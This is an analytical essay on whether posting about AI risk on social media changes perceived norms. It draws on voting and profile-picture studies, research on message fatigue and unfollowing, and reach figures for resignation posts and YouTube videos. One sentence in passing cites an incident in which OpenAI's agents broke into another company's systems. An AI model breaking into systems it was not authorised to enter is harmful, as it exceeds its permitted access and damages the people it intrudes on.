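The two columns are not exactly comparable because in 2012 the researchers counted about five close friends per person instead of ten, and their direct estimate included people who may not have logged in that day.

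The 2012 experiment matters more for ordinary sharing because it tested the message at the top of the page separately from stories in the feed. The stories reported that a particular friend had voted, and they appeared among everyone's photos and links, as a shared article does. Their estimated effect on the people who could see them was 0.10 points (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.26), which Jones and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The effect did not spread to those people's close friends either.

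If the true effect were 0.10 percentage points, the woman whose posts reach 60 people would produce one extra voter for about every 17 posts. That is a high estimate for a single post, because people in the experiment could see stories about several friends. But the stories had no button to click and no link to a polling place, and the researchers suggest that competition from other posts about the election weakened their effect. Posts about AI risk face less competition in most people's feeds than posts about a presidential election do on polling day.

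Neither experiment measured whether people changed their estimates of how many others were voting. The faces might have worked by changing a perceived norm, by reminding people of the date, or by making them want their friends to see that they had voted too. Bond and colleagues think some of the spread probably happened face to face, which would explain why close friends mattered so much. If so, a post about AI may achieve most when it gives the sharer's family or housemates a reason to bring up the subject in person.

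Voting is also an easy case, because nearly everyone already approves of it and it takes place on a fixed day. An AI risk campaign first has to convince people that there is something worth doing.

### Changing a profile picture

Publicly supporting same-sex marriage was more contentious. In March 2013, before the Supreme Court considered two earlier marriage cases, the Human Rights Campaign, an American gay rights group, asked its Facebook followers to change their profile pictures to an equals sign. About 3 million people did so within a week, and 106 million users were exposed to the pictures. State and Adamic, in *The Diffusion of Support in an Online Social Movement*, used Facebook's records to study who joined in and when.

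Women who changed their pictures had typically seen eight friends do it first, and men had seen ten. By contrast, people typically passed on popular rumour photos after one or two friends had shared them. State and Adamic attribute the difference to risk and effort. Displaying the equals sign could start a quarrel with friends who disagreed, and it required downloading the picture and uploading it again. They regard the campaign as a complex contagion.

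Their statistical model compared people with similar politics, religion, age and habits on Facebook. Relative to someone with no friends who had changed their pictures, the odds of changing one's own were:

- about 2.2 times as high with one such friend;
- 3.7 times with two;
- 5.1 times with three;
- 6.0 times with four;
- 6.6 times with five.

The odds hardly rose beyond about six friends. The second and third friends each raised the odds slightly more than the first did, which supports the idea that a post about AI is most useful in a circle where one or two people have already brought up the subject.

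These figures probably exaggerate the influence of friends. People tend to have friends like themselves, so someone with five participating friends was more likely to join in anyway, and the model can't fully control for this. Participants were also disproportionately people who already agreed. Among users who had seen a friend's equals sign, 0.8% of conservatives adopted it, compared with 12.5% of those who called themselves very liberal and 32.5% of those who followed the Human Rights Campaign.

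State and Adamic measured participation, and a person can put up an equals sign without having changed her opinion. They also did not ask the other 100 million or so people whether the pictures had changed their idea of what their friends thought. The pictures plausibly did. National support for same-sex marriage had risen to 58% from roughly half only three years earlier, and the researchers point out that many people may not have noticed. A wave of profile pictures could have updated their impressions. AI risk campaigners might hope for a similar effect if public concern is growing faster than people realise, but one or two pictures would not be enough.

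### Counts of likes

A viewer who doesn't know the sharer can still see how many people liked the post. In *Can ♥s Change Minds*, Conzo et al. (2023) tested whether like counts affect opinions on policy. In July 2020, they showed people in the United States, Ireland and Italy six tweets by strangers about COVID-19. Three tweets put public health first and three put the economy first. For some participants, the health tweets had 50 to 100 likes and the economy tweets had no more than 10. For others, the like counts were reversed. An American control group saw low like counts on all six tweets.

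The numbers made no difference to the policy views of the 1,384 people in the main analysis. One reason may be that few people looked at them. When the researchers asked afterwards which side had received more likes, only 33.8% answered correctly.

Results were different for the 359 people who spent more than an hour a day on Facebook or Twitter, whose opinions shifted by about 0.12 s.d. towards the side with more likes. The shift was concentrated in those who could say which side had more likes, about a tenth of all participants, and reached 0.38 s.d. in that group. This figure is less reliable because people may be more likely to notice and remember a count that favours their own view. Conzo et al. describe the subgroup results as exploratory.

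In the American sample, the researchers also tried to strengthen the effect by first drawing some participants' attention to the number of likes on an unrelated tweet, but the effect on heavy users disappeared. Perhaps people who think about a like count realise how little they can learn from it, though the extra questions may also have made the exercise feel like a test.

Choosing lockdown policy as the subject probably made an effect more likely, because few people had firm views on it in July 2020, much as few have firm views on how to regulate superintelligence. If likes from strangers did not change most opinions even then, supporters who like one another's AI posts to make them look popular are unlikely to change many minds that way. Likes from people the viewer knows might matter more, as Conzo et al. acknowledge, and likes can still help a post's ranking.

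### A small minority writes most of the posts

Even if visible support changes perceived norms, it might change them for the worse. Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel (2024) argue that social media works like a funhouse mirror because a small and often extreme minority produces most of what people see. They write in their abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority of toxic online content*, that norms on social media tend to be more extreme than those offline and can leave people with false beliefs about what others think. In an article quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*, Van Bavel says that 10% of users produce roughly 97% of political tweets.

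An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose the most active 100 people in a group of 1,000 write 97% of the posts about AI. Half of them are worried about AI, compared with a fifth of the other 900. That makes 230 worried people, or 23% of the group. But about 49% of the posts express worry, with 48.5 percentage points coming from the active people and 0.6 from everyone else. A viewer who judged opinion by counting posts would think worry was about twice as common as it is.

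The feed could equally make worry look rarer than it is, if most of the active 100 thought the danger was nonsense. Each post from a worried person would then make the picture more accurate. Whether more posting corrects people's estimates or inflates them depends on who is already posting.

Social media may give political parties, as well as friends, the wrong impression of public opinion. University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) argues that a small, highly active group can influence parties and the policies they pursue. If so, persistent posting might help an AI campaign influence politicians even if it didn't change public opinion. But the campaign's opponents can do the same, and a politician who discovers that most of the support came from a few hundred accounts has a reason to ignore the next wave of posts.

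### When viewers discount what they see

Many people have noticed that the same few acquaintances post about politics all the time. A viewer who knows this might treat a post about AI from one of them as evidence only about that person. She could even conclude that only people like him worry about AI, which is the opposite of what he wants her to think.

Weaver and colleagues' results suggest that viewers only partly discount in this way when the speaker is a stranger. They may discount more when the speaker is a relative who posts about AI every day.

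Viewers may also discount posts that they suspect are part of a paid campaign. If one organisation pays thirty people to post, a viewer who finds out has good reason to treat their posts as closer to one opinion than to thirty. She may then begin to doubt unpaid posts that look similar. Since advocacy groups do fund some AI risk content, an unpaid supporter who forwards a polished video could arouse this suspicion. It would probably help if the supporter added a sentence in her own words about why she is worried, because a campaign is less likely to have written it.

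Defenders of sharing can reply that most people who share are neither extreme nor paid. In the invented example, the quiet 900 write only 3 of every 100 posts, so readers of the feed learn almost nothing about what they think. When one of them posts about AI, she supplies the missing information. A post from a friend who usually writes about her garden and has never shown interest in technology is better evidence that ordinary people are worried than a post from an activist, and viewers may recognise this.

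None of the experiments described here compared a known, moderate friend with a known campaigner, and the nearest evidence is indirect. Bond and colleagues found that close friends influenced voting and other friends did not, but a close friend can be an extremist. In the creator experiment, viewers trusted the mostly apolitical creators more than the political ones, but the creators were skilled performers whom the viewers had never met.

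A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could show people the same warning about AI under the name of a friend who rarely posts about politics, a friend who does so constantly, or a creator whose sponsor is disclosed. They could then ask viewers how many of their acquaintances they think are worried, and whether they are worried themselves. Comparing the answers across sources would show how much viewers discount each one and whether that affects their own worry.

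### Thirty posts from one person, or one from each of thirty

Suppose a nurse's contacts write thirty posts about AI risk over a year, with either one colleague writing all of them or thirty acquaintances writing one each. If she has a 15% chance of seeing any given post, as in the earlier examples, she sees four or five in either case.

| | One colleague posts thirty times | Thirty acquaintances post once each |
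|---|---|---|
| Posts she sees, on average | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Different people she sees posting, on average | 1 | 4.5 |
| Her odds of joining in, relative to having no friends who post | about 2.2 times | about 6 times |

The last row uses the odds from the equals-sign campaign, so it is only a guide to what might happen with AI, and it probably overstates friends' influence in both columns. That study counted friends, so its results don't show what the colleague's other twenty-nine posts would add.

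If people judged opinion as Weaver's participants did, thirty posts from one colleague would have nearly the same effect on the nurse as posts from thirty acquaintances, because she would see the same idea repeatedly either way. The difference grows when she considers who is posting. She can attribute one colleague's posts to his personality, but to explain away posts from thirty acquaintances, she would have to believe that they had all become obsessed at once or that somebody had organised them. Organisation becomes a more plausible explanation if they all post the same graphic on the same morning.

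Thirty acquaintances are also more likely than a single colleague to include someone she is close to. If 7% of her friendships are close, as in the 2010 Facebook data, about two of the thirty will be close friends. But if the colleague is her best friend, he may affect what she does more than the twenty-eight acquaintances who aren't close friends combined, since Facebook's researchers found no sign that ordinary friends affected turnout.

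The colleague is only one person, and after his first few posts, nearly everyone who will learn that he worries about AI has learned it. From then on, he would probably shift the perceived norm more by asking two or three friends who privately agree with him to say so once, in their own words, than by continuing to post. The best people to ask would be those whose views on AI nobody has heard.

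## Audience fatigue and avoidance

Someone who posts about AI risk thirty times a year may gradually lose followers' attention. Followers might scroll past because they have read the same thing before, find the posts frightening, dislike lectures, or can't see what they are supposed to do. People call all of these reactions fatigue, but the person posting would have to respond to each one differently. Posting less often might relieve boredom, for example, but it wouldn't help followers who don't know how to reduce the danger.

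### Boredom, dread, resistance and helplessness

*Message fatigue* is weariness from long exposure to similar messages on one subject. *No more messages*, a review of 35 studies, found that most of those with numerical data used a definition and scale that So, Kim and Cohen published in 2017. People rate how much they agree with a series of statements. According to *Tailoring dengue health communication*, some statements are about the messages (whether there are too many, and whether they repeat each other) and others are about the person's reaction (exhaustion and tedium). One statement in *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value* is "Messages about COVID-19 are all beginning to sound the same to me." Another, in *The Relationship between Future Anxiety Due to COVID-19 and Vigilance*, is that health messages about the virus "make me want to sigh."

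*Revisiting the Psychometric Properties of the Message Fatigue Scale* (2025) concluded that the scale reliably measures a single thing, but that thing may include disagreement with the message as well as boredom. Someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense will readily agree that she is sick of hearing about it, even if she has only seen three posts.

Survey researchers measure avoidance of distressing news by asking people how often they avoid the news and why. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* distinguishes between being tired of hearing about COVID-19 and being tired of following the rules. One statement on the scale is about changing the subject when friends or family bring up the virus, which is similar to skipping a friend's post. Few people have done enough about AI risk to be tired of acting on it, so being tired of hearing about it is probably the larger problem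 for now.

*Reactance* is resistance to being told what to think or do. Researchers measure it through people's anger and negative thoughts about a message. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), which pools earlier studies, found that persuasion was weaker when anger (a correlation of −0.23) or negative thoughts (−0.18) were greater, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Messages about what people stood to lose provoked no more reactance than messages about what they stood to gain. If that holds for AI, a post about danger needn't annoy people more than a hopeful one.

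Researchers sometimes measure helplessness by asking people to rate it in a list of emotions, and they may also infer it when a frightening message makes people try less hard. It is closely related to low response efficacy, or doubt that acting would help. After a former researcher's warning went viral, the AI reporter Emily Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. The warning named no law to pass, no project to stop and no executive who should resign, so she thought it more likely to create anxiety than change. Her column is one journalist's impression and doesn't show how most readers reacted.

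### What surveys say about worn-out audiences

Many Americans were tired of politics on social media long before AI risk became a popular subject. In a Pew Research Center survey of more than 4,500 adults, 37% of social media users said they were worn out by the amount of political content they saw, while 20% liked seeing lots of it (KVPR, *Many 'Worn Out' By Campaign, Survey Of Social Media Users Shows*, 2016). The proportion who felt worn out rose to 46% in 2019 (Pew Research Center, *46% of U.S. social media users say they are ‘worn out’*) and 55% in July 2020 (Pew Research Center, *55% of U.S. social media users say they are ‘worn out’*, 2020). The July 2020 survey sampled 10,211 adults and asked about how many political posts and discussions they see (eMarketer, *US Social Media Users Who Are Worn Out*, 2020).

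These questions measure complaints about the volume of news, and people can complain but keep reading. More recent surveys also cover behavior. Pew Research Center's *About half of Americans say they are worn out by news* reports that in a December 2025 survey of 3,560 American adults, 52% said they were worn out by the amount of news these days, 34% said they were not, and 14% were unsure. Two-thirds had at some time stopped getting news from a particular source, and 60% had at some time cut back on news overall. These last two figures would include anyone who did so years ago but now follows the news closely.

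The Reuters Institute, which surveys news audiences in many countries, found that 40% of people sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017 (Media Confidential, 2025). The top reasons were that the news worsened their mood and that the amount of it wore them out. A warning about human extinction could put off the first group by upsetting them and the second by adding to the amount they see.

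Distress doesn't always lead to avoidance. Swenson and Kinnard's *Many Democrats are stressed out by the news* describes a 2026 poll of 2,101 Americans and reports that many Democrats found the news stressful but couldn't turn away from it.

Talker Research (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 54% were "getting tired of hearing" about AI. The survey also found that 46% thought AI was everywhere and almost impossible to escape, and another 29% thought social media or work was mostly pushing it on them. But Idaho Business Review's *Majority of Americans tired of hearing about AI despite widespread use* (2026) describes people as weary of constantly hearing about the technology's necessity and benefits, which is closer to weariness with advertising than with warnings.

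Someone tired of hype might welcome a friend's critical post, or might skip anything with "AI" in the headline before finding out whether it is hype or criticism. The poll can't show which reaction is more common. It also came before the viral warning in September, so the number of people tired of AI warnings in particular may have changed since.

### Muting, hiding and unfollowing

The most direct evidence on people who post too often about one subject dates from 2012. Pew Research Center's *Social networking sites and politics* reports that 10% of users of social networking sites had blocked, unfriended or hidden someone for posting too frequently about politics, and 9% had done so because a post was offensive or they disagreed with it. KVPR reports that by 2016, 39% had blocked or unfriended someone or changed their settings over politics, though the two surveys asked about different sets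 of actions.

If one user in ten has dropped a friend for posting too much about politics, the chance that any given friend will drop a particular poster is still much lower than 10%. Suppose each user has 200 friends and those who dropped anyone dropped only one. Then one friendship in 2,000 has ended this way. But if only five of each user's 200 friends post constantly, and all the dropped friends come from that group, a constant poster has lost about one friend in 50.

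Users mostly dropped people they were not close to. In the 2012 survey, 67% of those who had dropped someone for any of the political reasons had dropped a distant friend or acquaintance, 31% a close friend and 18% a relative. These figures overlap because some had dropped several people. Losing distant contacts is bad for reach, because they are the most likely to be new to AI risk. It matters less for the claim about norms if close friends have most of the influence, as the Facebook voting experiments suggest.

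In the same survey, 38% of users had learned from a post that someone's political beliefs were different from what they had thought. This is somewhat encouraging for sharers. Posts do sometimes change how people see a friend, which is the first step in the norm claim.

Records from Twitter fit the survey answers. *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders* (2024) cites earlier findings that people are more likely to unfollow accounts that post in bursts or repeat what others already provide, and less likely to unfollow someone who follows them back. *Why Did They #Unfollow Me?* (2018) cites interviews in which 20 of 22 people said they had unfollowed someone over a burst of tweets. People can also start paying less attention to an account before they unfollow it. *Scheduling Broadcasts in a Network of Timelines* (2016) describes an eye-tracking study in which people looked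 less at a user's tweets when more than five appeared in a short viewing session. It also cites Facebook users who found frequent posting especially irritating from people they weren't close to.

*The Bursty Dynamics of the Twitter Information Network* (Myers and Leskovec, 2014) tracked 13.1 million English-speaking users during November 2011 and recorded 39.2 million unfollows. Among accounts with 1,000 to 2,000 followers, those that tweeted about ten times that month lost the fewest followers, while those that tweeted much less or much more lost more.

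The research doesn't establish ten tweets a month as a safe limit for posts about AI risk. The researchers counted tweets on every subject and didn't assign anyone to post more or less, so the accounts may have differed in other ways. Users also lose followers for no obvious reason. A typical user with 100 followers lost three and gained ten in a month, so losing two followers after a post about AI doesn't show that the post drove them away.

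Myers and Leskovec also found that many followers sometimes left an account at about the same time. Those who left tended to post about different things from the account's owner, so the remaining followers were more alike. If AI posts have the same effect, a sharer's least interested followers will leave first, and her average likes per follower may rise even as she loses the people she most wanted to reach.

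Muting is harder to study because the person muted never finds out. It can also affect people who did nothing to cause it. A nurse who mutes the word "AI" on X after a month of her colleague's posts will also miss her sister's first post that uses the word.

### The climate experiment in 63 countries

Weariness and distress matter most to a campaign if they change what people do. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested this by running the same online experiment in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. Each of the 59,440 people who passed its attention checks was randomly assigned either one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change or an unrelated passage from *Great Expectations*.

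The experiment measured four outcomes. In random order, participants rated their belief in climate change from 0 to 100, rated their support for nine policies on a similar scale, and said whether they would share a piece of climate information on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task to get trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They got one real tree planted for each page they completed, up to eight, and could stop at any time.

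One of the 11 messages was deliberately gloomy. Participants read about the consequences of climate change alongside pictures, and read that anyone worried about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Before and after reading, they rated how hopeful, anxious, angry and helpless they felt about climate change, among other emotions.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1% compared with the control group (94% probability that the true figure was between 9.8% and 14.6%), more than any other message. It even worked on people who mostly didn't believe in climate change. But participants who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. None of the 11 interventions increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

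The effects on opinion were smaller. Presenting climate change as close to home raised belief the most, by 2.3 points. Writing a letter to a child who would read it decades later raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. The gloomy message lowered support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was between 0 and about 65. The average participant started at 85.7, so most were above that range. If fewer people firmly believe in AI risk than in climate change, more of a sharer's audience may be in the range where the gloomy message lowered support.

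A campaign that measured its success by reposts would have chosen the gloomy message and missed the drop in effort. The experiment's results are consistent with several explanations for that drop.

The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so participants may have planted fewer trees because they wanted to finish the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, some of the reductions remained, while five other interventions, not including the gloomy message, increased planting. Participants may also have felt helpless, since planting eight trees may look pointless to someone who has just read about the end of the world as they know it. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention both explanations but don't claim to have settled the question.

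People may also have felt they had done their part by agreeing to share. In all 12 groups, participants who were willing to share planted more trees than those who weren't, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because keen people tend to do more of everything. In an invented example, 60 of 100 people in a control group are willing to share and plant six trees each, while the other 40 plant four each, for an average of 5.2. After a gloomy message, 70 are willing to share and plant 5.5 each, while the other 30 plant 3.5 each. The average falls to 4.9, even though sharers still plant more than non-sharers.

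Other details limit how far the result applies to AI posts. Participants agreed to share a separate tip, not the gloomy text itself. The tip said that cutting out meat and dairy for two meals a day could reduce food-related emissions by 60%, and called this an easy way to fight climate change. The experiment therefore shows that gloom made readers more willing to pass something on, but it doesn't show that gloomy posts spread further. It also measured stated willingness rather than actual sharing, and the analysis of sharing left out the third of participants who didn't use social media.

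The tournament also directly tested the effect of correcting a perceived norm. One group guessed what percentage of people in their country considered climate change a global emergency, then saw the real figure. This had no effect on belief, policy support or willingness to share, and it reduced tree planting. Similar information had increased donations in the American experiment by Andre and colleagues. Time may again explain part of the difference, since this was one of the five interventions that increased planting after the adjustment. Still, the evidence that correcting people's estimates of others' concern leads them to act looks weaker than it did from the American results alone.

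Some popular approaches besides gloom also fall short. A later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people their own carbon footprint, which major environmental agencies promote, failed to change their behaviour. Other strategies did better. An AI campaigner can't assume that adding just any small personal task to a warning will stop people feeling helpless.

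### How many posts are too many?

People who are tired of hearing a message are harder to persuade, on average. *Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* (2024) combined 18 studies with 24,236 participants. People with more message fatigue were less inclined to follow a message's advice and more inclined to hold beliefs that contradicted it. The average correlation was −0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation between people. Results varied widely between studies, mostly for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

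The causation behind a correlation like this can run in either direction. People who never intended to lose weight may tire of messages about obesity faster than those who did. Experiments could separate the two, but only seven of the 35 studies in *No more messages* were experiments. COVID-19 was the most common subject, and few people will ever see as much about AI risk as people saw about COVID-19 in 2020.

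Li and Shen (2026), in *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes*, surveyed 601 American adults about vaccine messages and reached 305 of them again later. In the second survey, people who were seeing more messages were more tired of them. But people who had seen more at the time of the first survey were *less* tired by the second, as were those who had intended to look for information. Perhaps people who are interested in a subject see more about it and don't get bored. Many of the most tired people may also have been among the half who didn't return.

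*How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* (2024) comes closest to testing how the number of messages affects an audience. The researchers varied how many advertisements about distracted driving people saw each day for nearly two weeks. Compared with control messages, the advertisements made people think harder about the message and resist it more, but didn't make them more fatigued or change their attitudes. The researchers looked for reactions that rose steadily, levelled off or reversed as exposures accumulated, and found only a steady rise in anger. Two weeks may be too short for boredom to develop, but it was long enough for irritation, so someone who shares AI risk content and takes silence for boredom may be annoying people instead.

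Repetition also has benefits. People tend to judge a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, and Weaver's focus-group experiments found that a repeated opinion seems more popular. Someone who finds the idea of AI causing human extinction absurd the first time may find it merely unusual by the fifth. In older research on repeated messages, persuasion rises with the first exposures and later falls. The peak will depend on the message and the audience, and none of the studies above locates it for a cause on social media. The eye-tracking figure of five tweets concerns attention, and the optimum of ten a month concerns unfollowing, so either could be far from the point where further posts stop persuading people.

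Fatigue also depends on the total coverage people see from every source. Gurr and Metag (2023), who study how people tire of a single news subject, treat prolonged news coverage as a key cause. One friend adds little to that total and can't do much to reduce it. People also respond differently to heavy coverage. In focus groups for Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Complicated Relationship With News*, a man in his 30s said nonstop COVID-19 coverage had become repetitive, while a man in his 40s said the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made him want to know all about the Middle East.

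Many people may still have seen very little content about AI risk. Forlini, who covers the subject for a living and had seen too many of these posts, opens her column with "Another day, another doomsday AI post". But she also writes that this was the first such warning to reach her group chat with reporters who don't cover technology. One of them, an arts and culture writer who was just starting to pay attention, asked what to do about the coming AI apocalypse.

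The nurse is probably more like the friend. She sees only four or five of her colleague's posts a year, which are unlikely to exhaust her unless she is hearing about AI everywhere else. The colleague is more likely to wear out the few people who see nearly everything he writes, such as close friends and other AI enthusiasts.

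## How far AI risk posts and videos have travelled

The number of people who have seen enough AI risk content to be tired of it depends on how far it has spread. Some of the reach figures are enormous, but they come from a handful of posts and videos, on platforms that count different things.

### What counts as a view

X adds a view each time a post appears on a signed-in user's screen, so someone who scrolls past it three times adds three views. TikTok counts a view as soon as a video starts to play. For long videos, YouTube generally requires the viewer to keep watching for a while, but it doesn't publish the exact rule. The platforms count views themselves, and their public totals don't show how many different people saw a post or video.

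Journalists often report views as if they were people. The most-viewed AI risk post on record is by Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Wired reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people within days. But X displays a count of views, so the number of people may be much lower.

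A post doesn't need a weighty subject to get that many views. In November 2024, a Cambridge graduate posted a photo of herself with her PhD thesis, and nine days later it had more than 116 million views, according to Times Higher Education's *Academic Twitter is dead, says Cambridge PhD trolled over thesis* (2024). Many of those views probably came from people who wanted to mock or defend the thesis.

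### Four posts on X

Three resignations and an essay allow a rough comparison of reach. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote in May 2024 that safety had come second to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, of Anthropic's safeguards team, wrote in February 2026 that the world was in peril. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence.

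Matt Shumer, the founder of an AI company, wrote the essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, for friends and family and posted it the day after Sharma's letter. It mainly warned that AI would take people's jobs and compared the moment to the weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic, though it also mentioned biological weapons and surveillance states.

The figures below for Leike and Sharma come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The count for Shumer's essay comes from SFist (2026), and the latest count for Coxon comes from *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026).

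| Post | Posted | Views | Time between posting and count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike's resignation | May 2024 | 6.1 million | not stated |
| Sharma's resignation | February 2026 | about 1 million | two days |
| Shumer's essay | February 2026 | 76.5 million | about two days |
| Coxon's resignation | September 2026 | 173 million | 17 days |

Coxon's post had 169 million views after five days and gained only about 4 million more in the next twelve.

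The total also covers only the first of the seven posts in his thread. The third post said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. When Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced the third post on 10 September, that post had 24.1 million views and the first had more than 100 million. So X showed the first post, which gave a vaguer warning, at least four times as often as the extinction claim.

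### Why Coxon's warning spread further

Many people put the difference down to timing. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. Lambert says the ground had dried out by September, after a year of AI breakthroughs and an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Lichtenberg points to growing opposition to data centres. Hardly anyone was campaigning against them when Leike resigned, but by September 2026 polls found that more than 70% of Americans opposed having one built nearby.

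Sharma and Shumer posted one day apart in February, but Shumer's essay got about 75 times as many views. Timing can't explain that difference, because the public mood was the same for both. Shumer's essay may have done better because he told readers what might happen to their own jobs, whereas Sharma wrote about several connected crises and his plan to study poetry. But the two men also differed in their followings and in much else. Anger about data centres is also often about electricity bills rather than extinction.

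Another explanation is that Coxon's colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic researchers endorsed Coxon's account, and OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution. paddo argues that the warning spread more because of these responses than because of its message, since researchers had been resigning with the same message for two years while their employers' senior staff stayed silent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* similarly says that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive", though prominent figures had been quoting such odds for years.

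The timing suggests that Hubinger's post could have helped Coxon's thread spread. Lambert links to both posts, and the timestamps in their ID numbers show that Hubinger posted about 83 minutes after Coxon, early enough to have affected most of the views. But Hubinger may have posted because the thread was already spreading. Shumer's essay also shows that a post can spread very widely without senior staff at a leading lab confirming a colleague's account.

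If endorsement did matter, it worked much as the norm claim predicts. Researchers who had kept their fears private saw others state the same fears and then spoke up too. That is encouraging for people who hope to start something similar among their friends, but the researchers were experts talking about their own workplace.

Press coverage also helped the thread spread. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread went up, and three accounts that cover AI policy quoted the thread within 15 minutes. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and well-known forecaster of AI disaster, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked advocacy groups to amplify the thread, which he calls normal practice. All this would have given Coxon a strong start. But Leike's post got less than a twentieth as many views, even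 though he left OpenAI amid heavy coverage of the company's boardroom disputes.

Repost counts give a rough idea of how much ordinary forwarding contributed. Sharma's post was reposted about once every 200 views (5,000 reposts and 1 million views), and Coxon's about once every 1,030 (164,000 reposts and 169 million views). Coxon's rate was about a fifth of Sharma's, perhaps because a post that spreads widely reaches people who care less about its subject. If each repost of Coxon's post brought in 100 new views, reposts would account for about 16 million views, or a tenth of the total. The rest would have come from Coxon's own followers, X's recommendations and people who looked for the post after hearing about it. The figure of 100 is a guess, and a few reposts by celebrities could have brought in far more.

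X's ranking software has changed since 2024, which makes it harder to compare Leike's post with the later ones. But posts on X could already reach a very large audience in 2024, the year Leike resigned and the thesis photo got its 116 million views.

Some of the gap may be luck. Lichtenberg describes *information cascades*, in which people copy a choice many others have visibly made instead of relying on their own judgement. A trivial early event, such as which account shares a post first, can start one. This fits the Twitter research in which interesting content and a good record did not reliably predict which posts would spread. It also means that 173 million views are no evidence that Coxon's warning was better founded than Sharma's.

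The four posts differ in too many ways to show which cause mattered most. By the second week of September, most of an ordinary supporter's friends on X had probably seen Coxon's thread or heard about it, so the norm claim could apply to reposting it, but the information claim hardly could.

### Forwarded and recommended videos

YouTube shows creators where their views come from. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to work on the world's biggest problems, has published some of these figures for AI in Context, its YouTube channel about AI risk. The channel's first long video dramatised AI 2027, a scenario of runaway AI progress that Kokotajlo co-wrote. The second was about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

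Messinger (2025) reports in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* that the team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views.

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| Views from outside YouTube | about 356,000 | about 30,000 |
| Average portion watched | 29% | 35% |
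| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |

By March 2026 the videos had passed 10 million and 3 million views, according to Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*.

Messinger treats the outside traffic as a sign of how much people shared each video on social media and in group chats. By that measure, sharing was a small part of the first video's success, since 24 of every 25 views started on YouTube. But outside traffic can also include clicks from news sites and newsletters, and 80,000 Hours had sent its newsletter to 500,000 people. It may also miss some links opened in private messages, because YouTube can't always tell where a viewer came from.

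Even so, 356,000 views is seven times the highest total the team had hoped for. And the figure may understate the effect of sharing. If a few hundred people follow a friend's link on the first day and most of them keep watching, YouTube has a reason to recommend the video to strangers, and it records those strangers' views as coming from its own recommendations. Messinger and Floyd rely on this when they ask supporters to share, like and comment on a later video to get "the algorithm on our side".

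Comparing the two videos gives a crude check. The first got 24 views from within YouTube for each one from outside. If recommendations were proportional to outside traffic, the second would have had about 710,000 views from within YouTube. It had about 2.7 million, or 90 for each outside view. The second video therefore did well on YouTube with little help from outside, although by then the channel had subscribers who would have seen it anyway.

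Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, urged his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. Surprisingly, Messinger saw no clear rise in views afterwards, though many new subscribers said they had come because of Green. A rise of 20,000 views would have been easy to miss in a total of 2.7 million, but would still be far more than any ordinary supporter could produce.

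YouTube also seems to have been better than 80,000 Hours at finding people who wanted to watch. Many of the AI 2027 video's first viewers came from the newsletter, and the proportion of people who clicked on the video when they saw it rose after that. This helps a video's reach but does less to change minds if YouTube's software succeeded by finding people already interested in AI. A supporter who sends the link to her aunt may reach someone to whom YouTube would never have recommended the video.

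Her share will also probably affect recommendations more for a new video from an unknown creator than for one with millions of views, because four extra viewers are a noticeable addition to an audience of 50.

### Borrowed audiences

A well-funded campaign can struggle to find viewers on its own channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel had a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A video it paid another creator to make with it had 1.6 million views, and an episode of Green's *SciShow* that it sponsored had 1.8 million, more than 200 times the total for its own channel.

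This doesn't show that people spread ControlAI's message. Many *SciShow* viewers watch whatever the programme puts out, and professional creators tend to make better videos than campaign groups. But those viewers came for science, so they were probably less like-minded than people who would choose to follow ControlAI.

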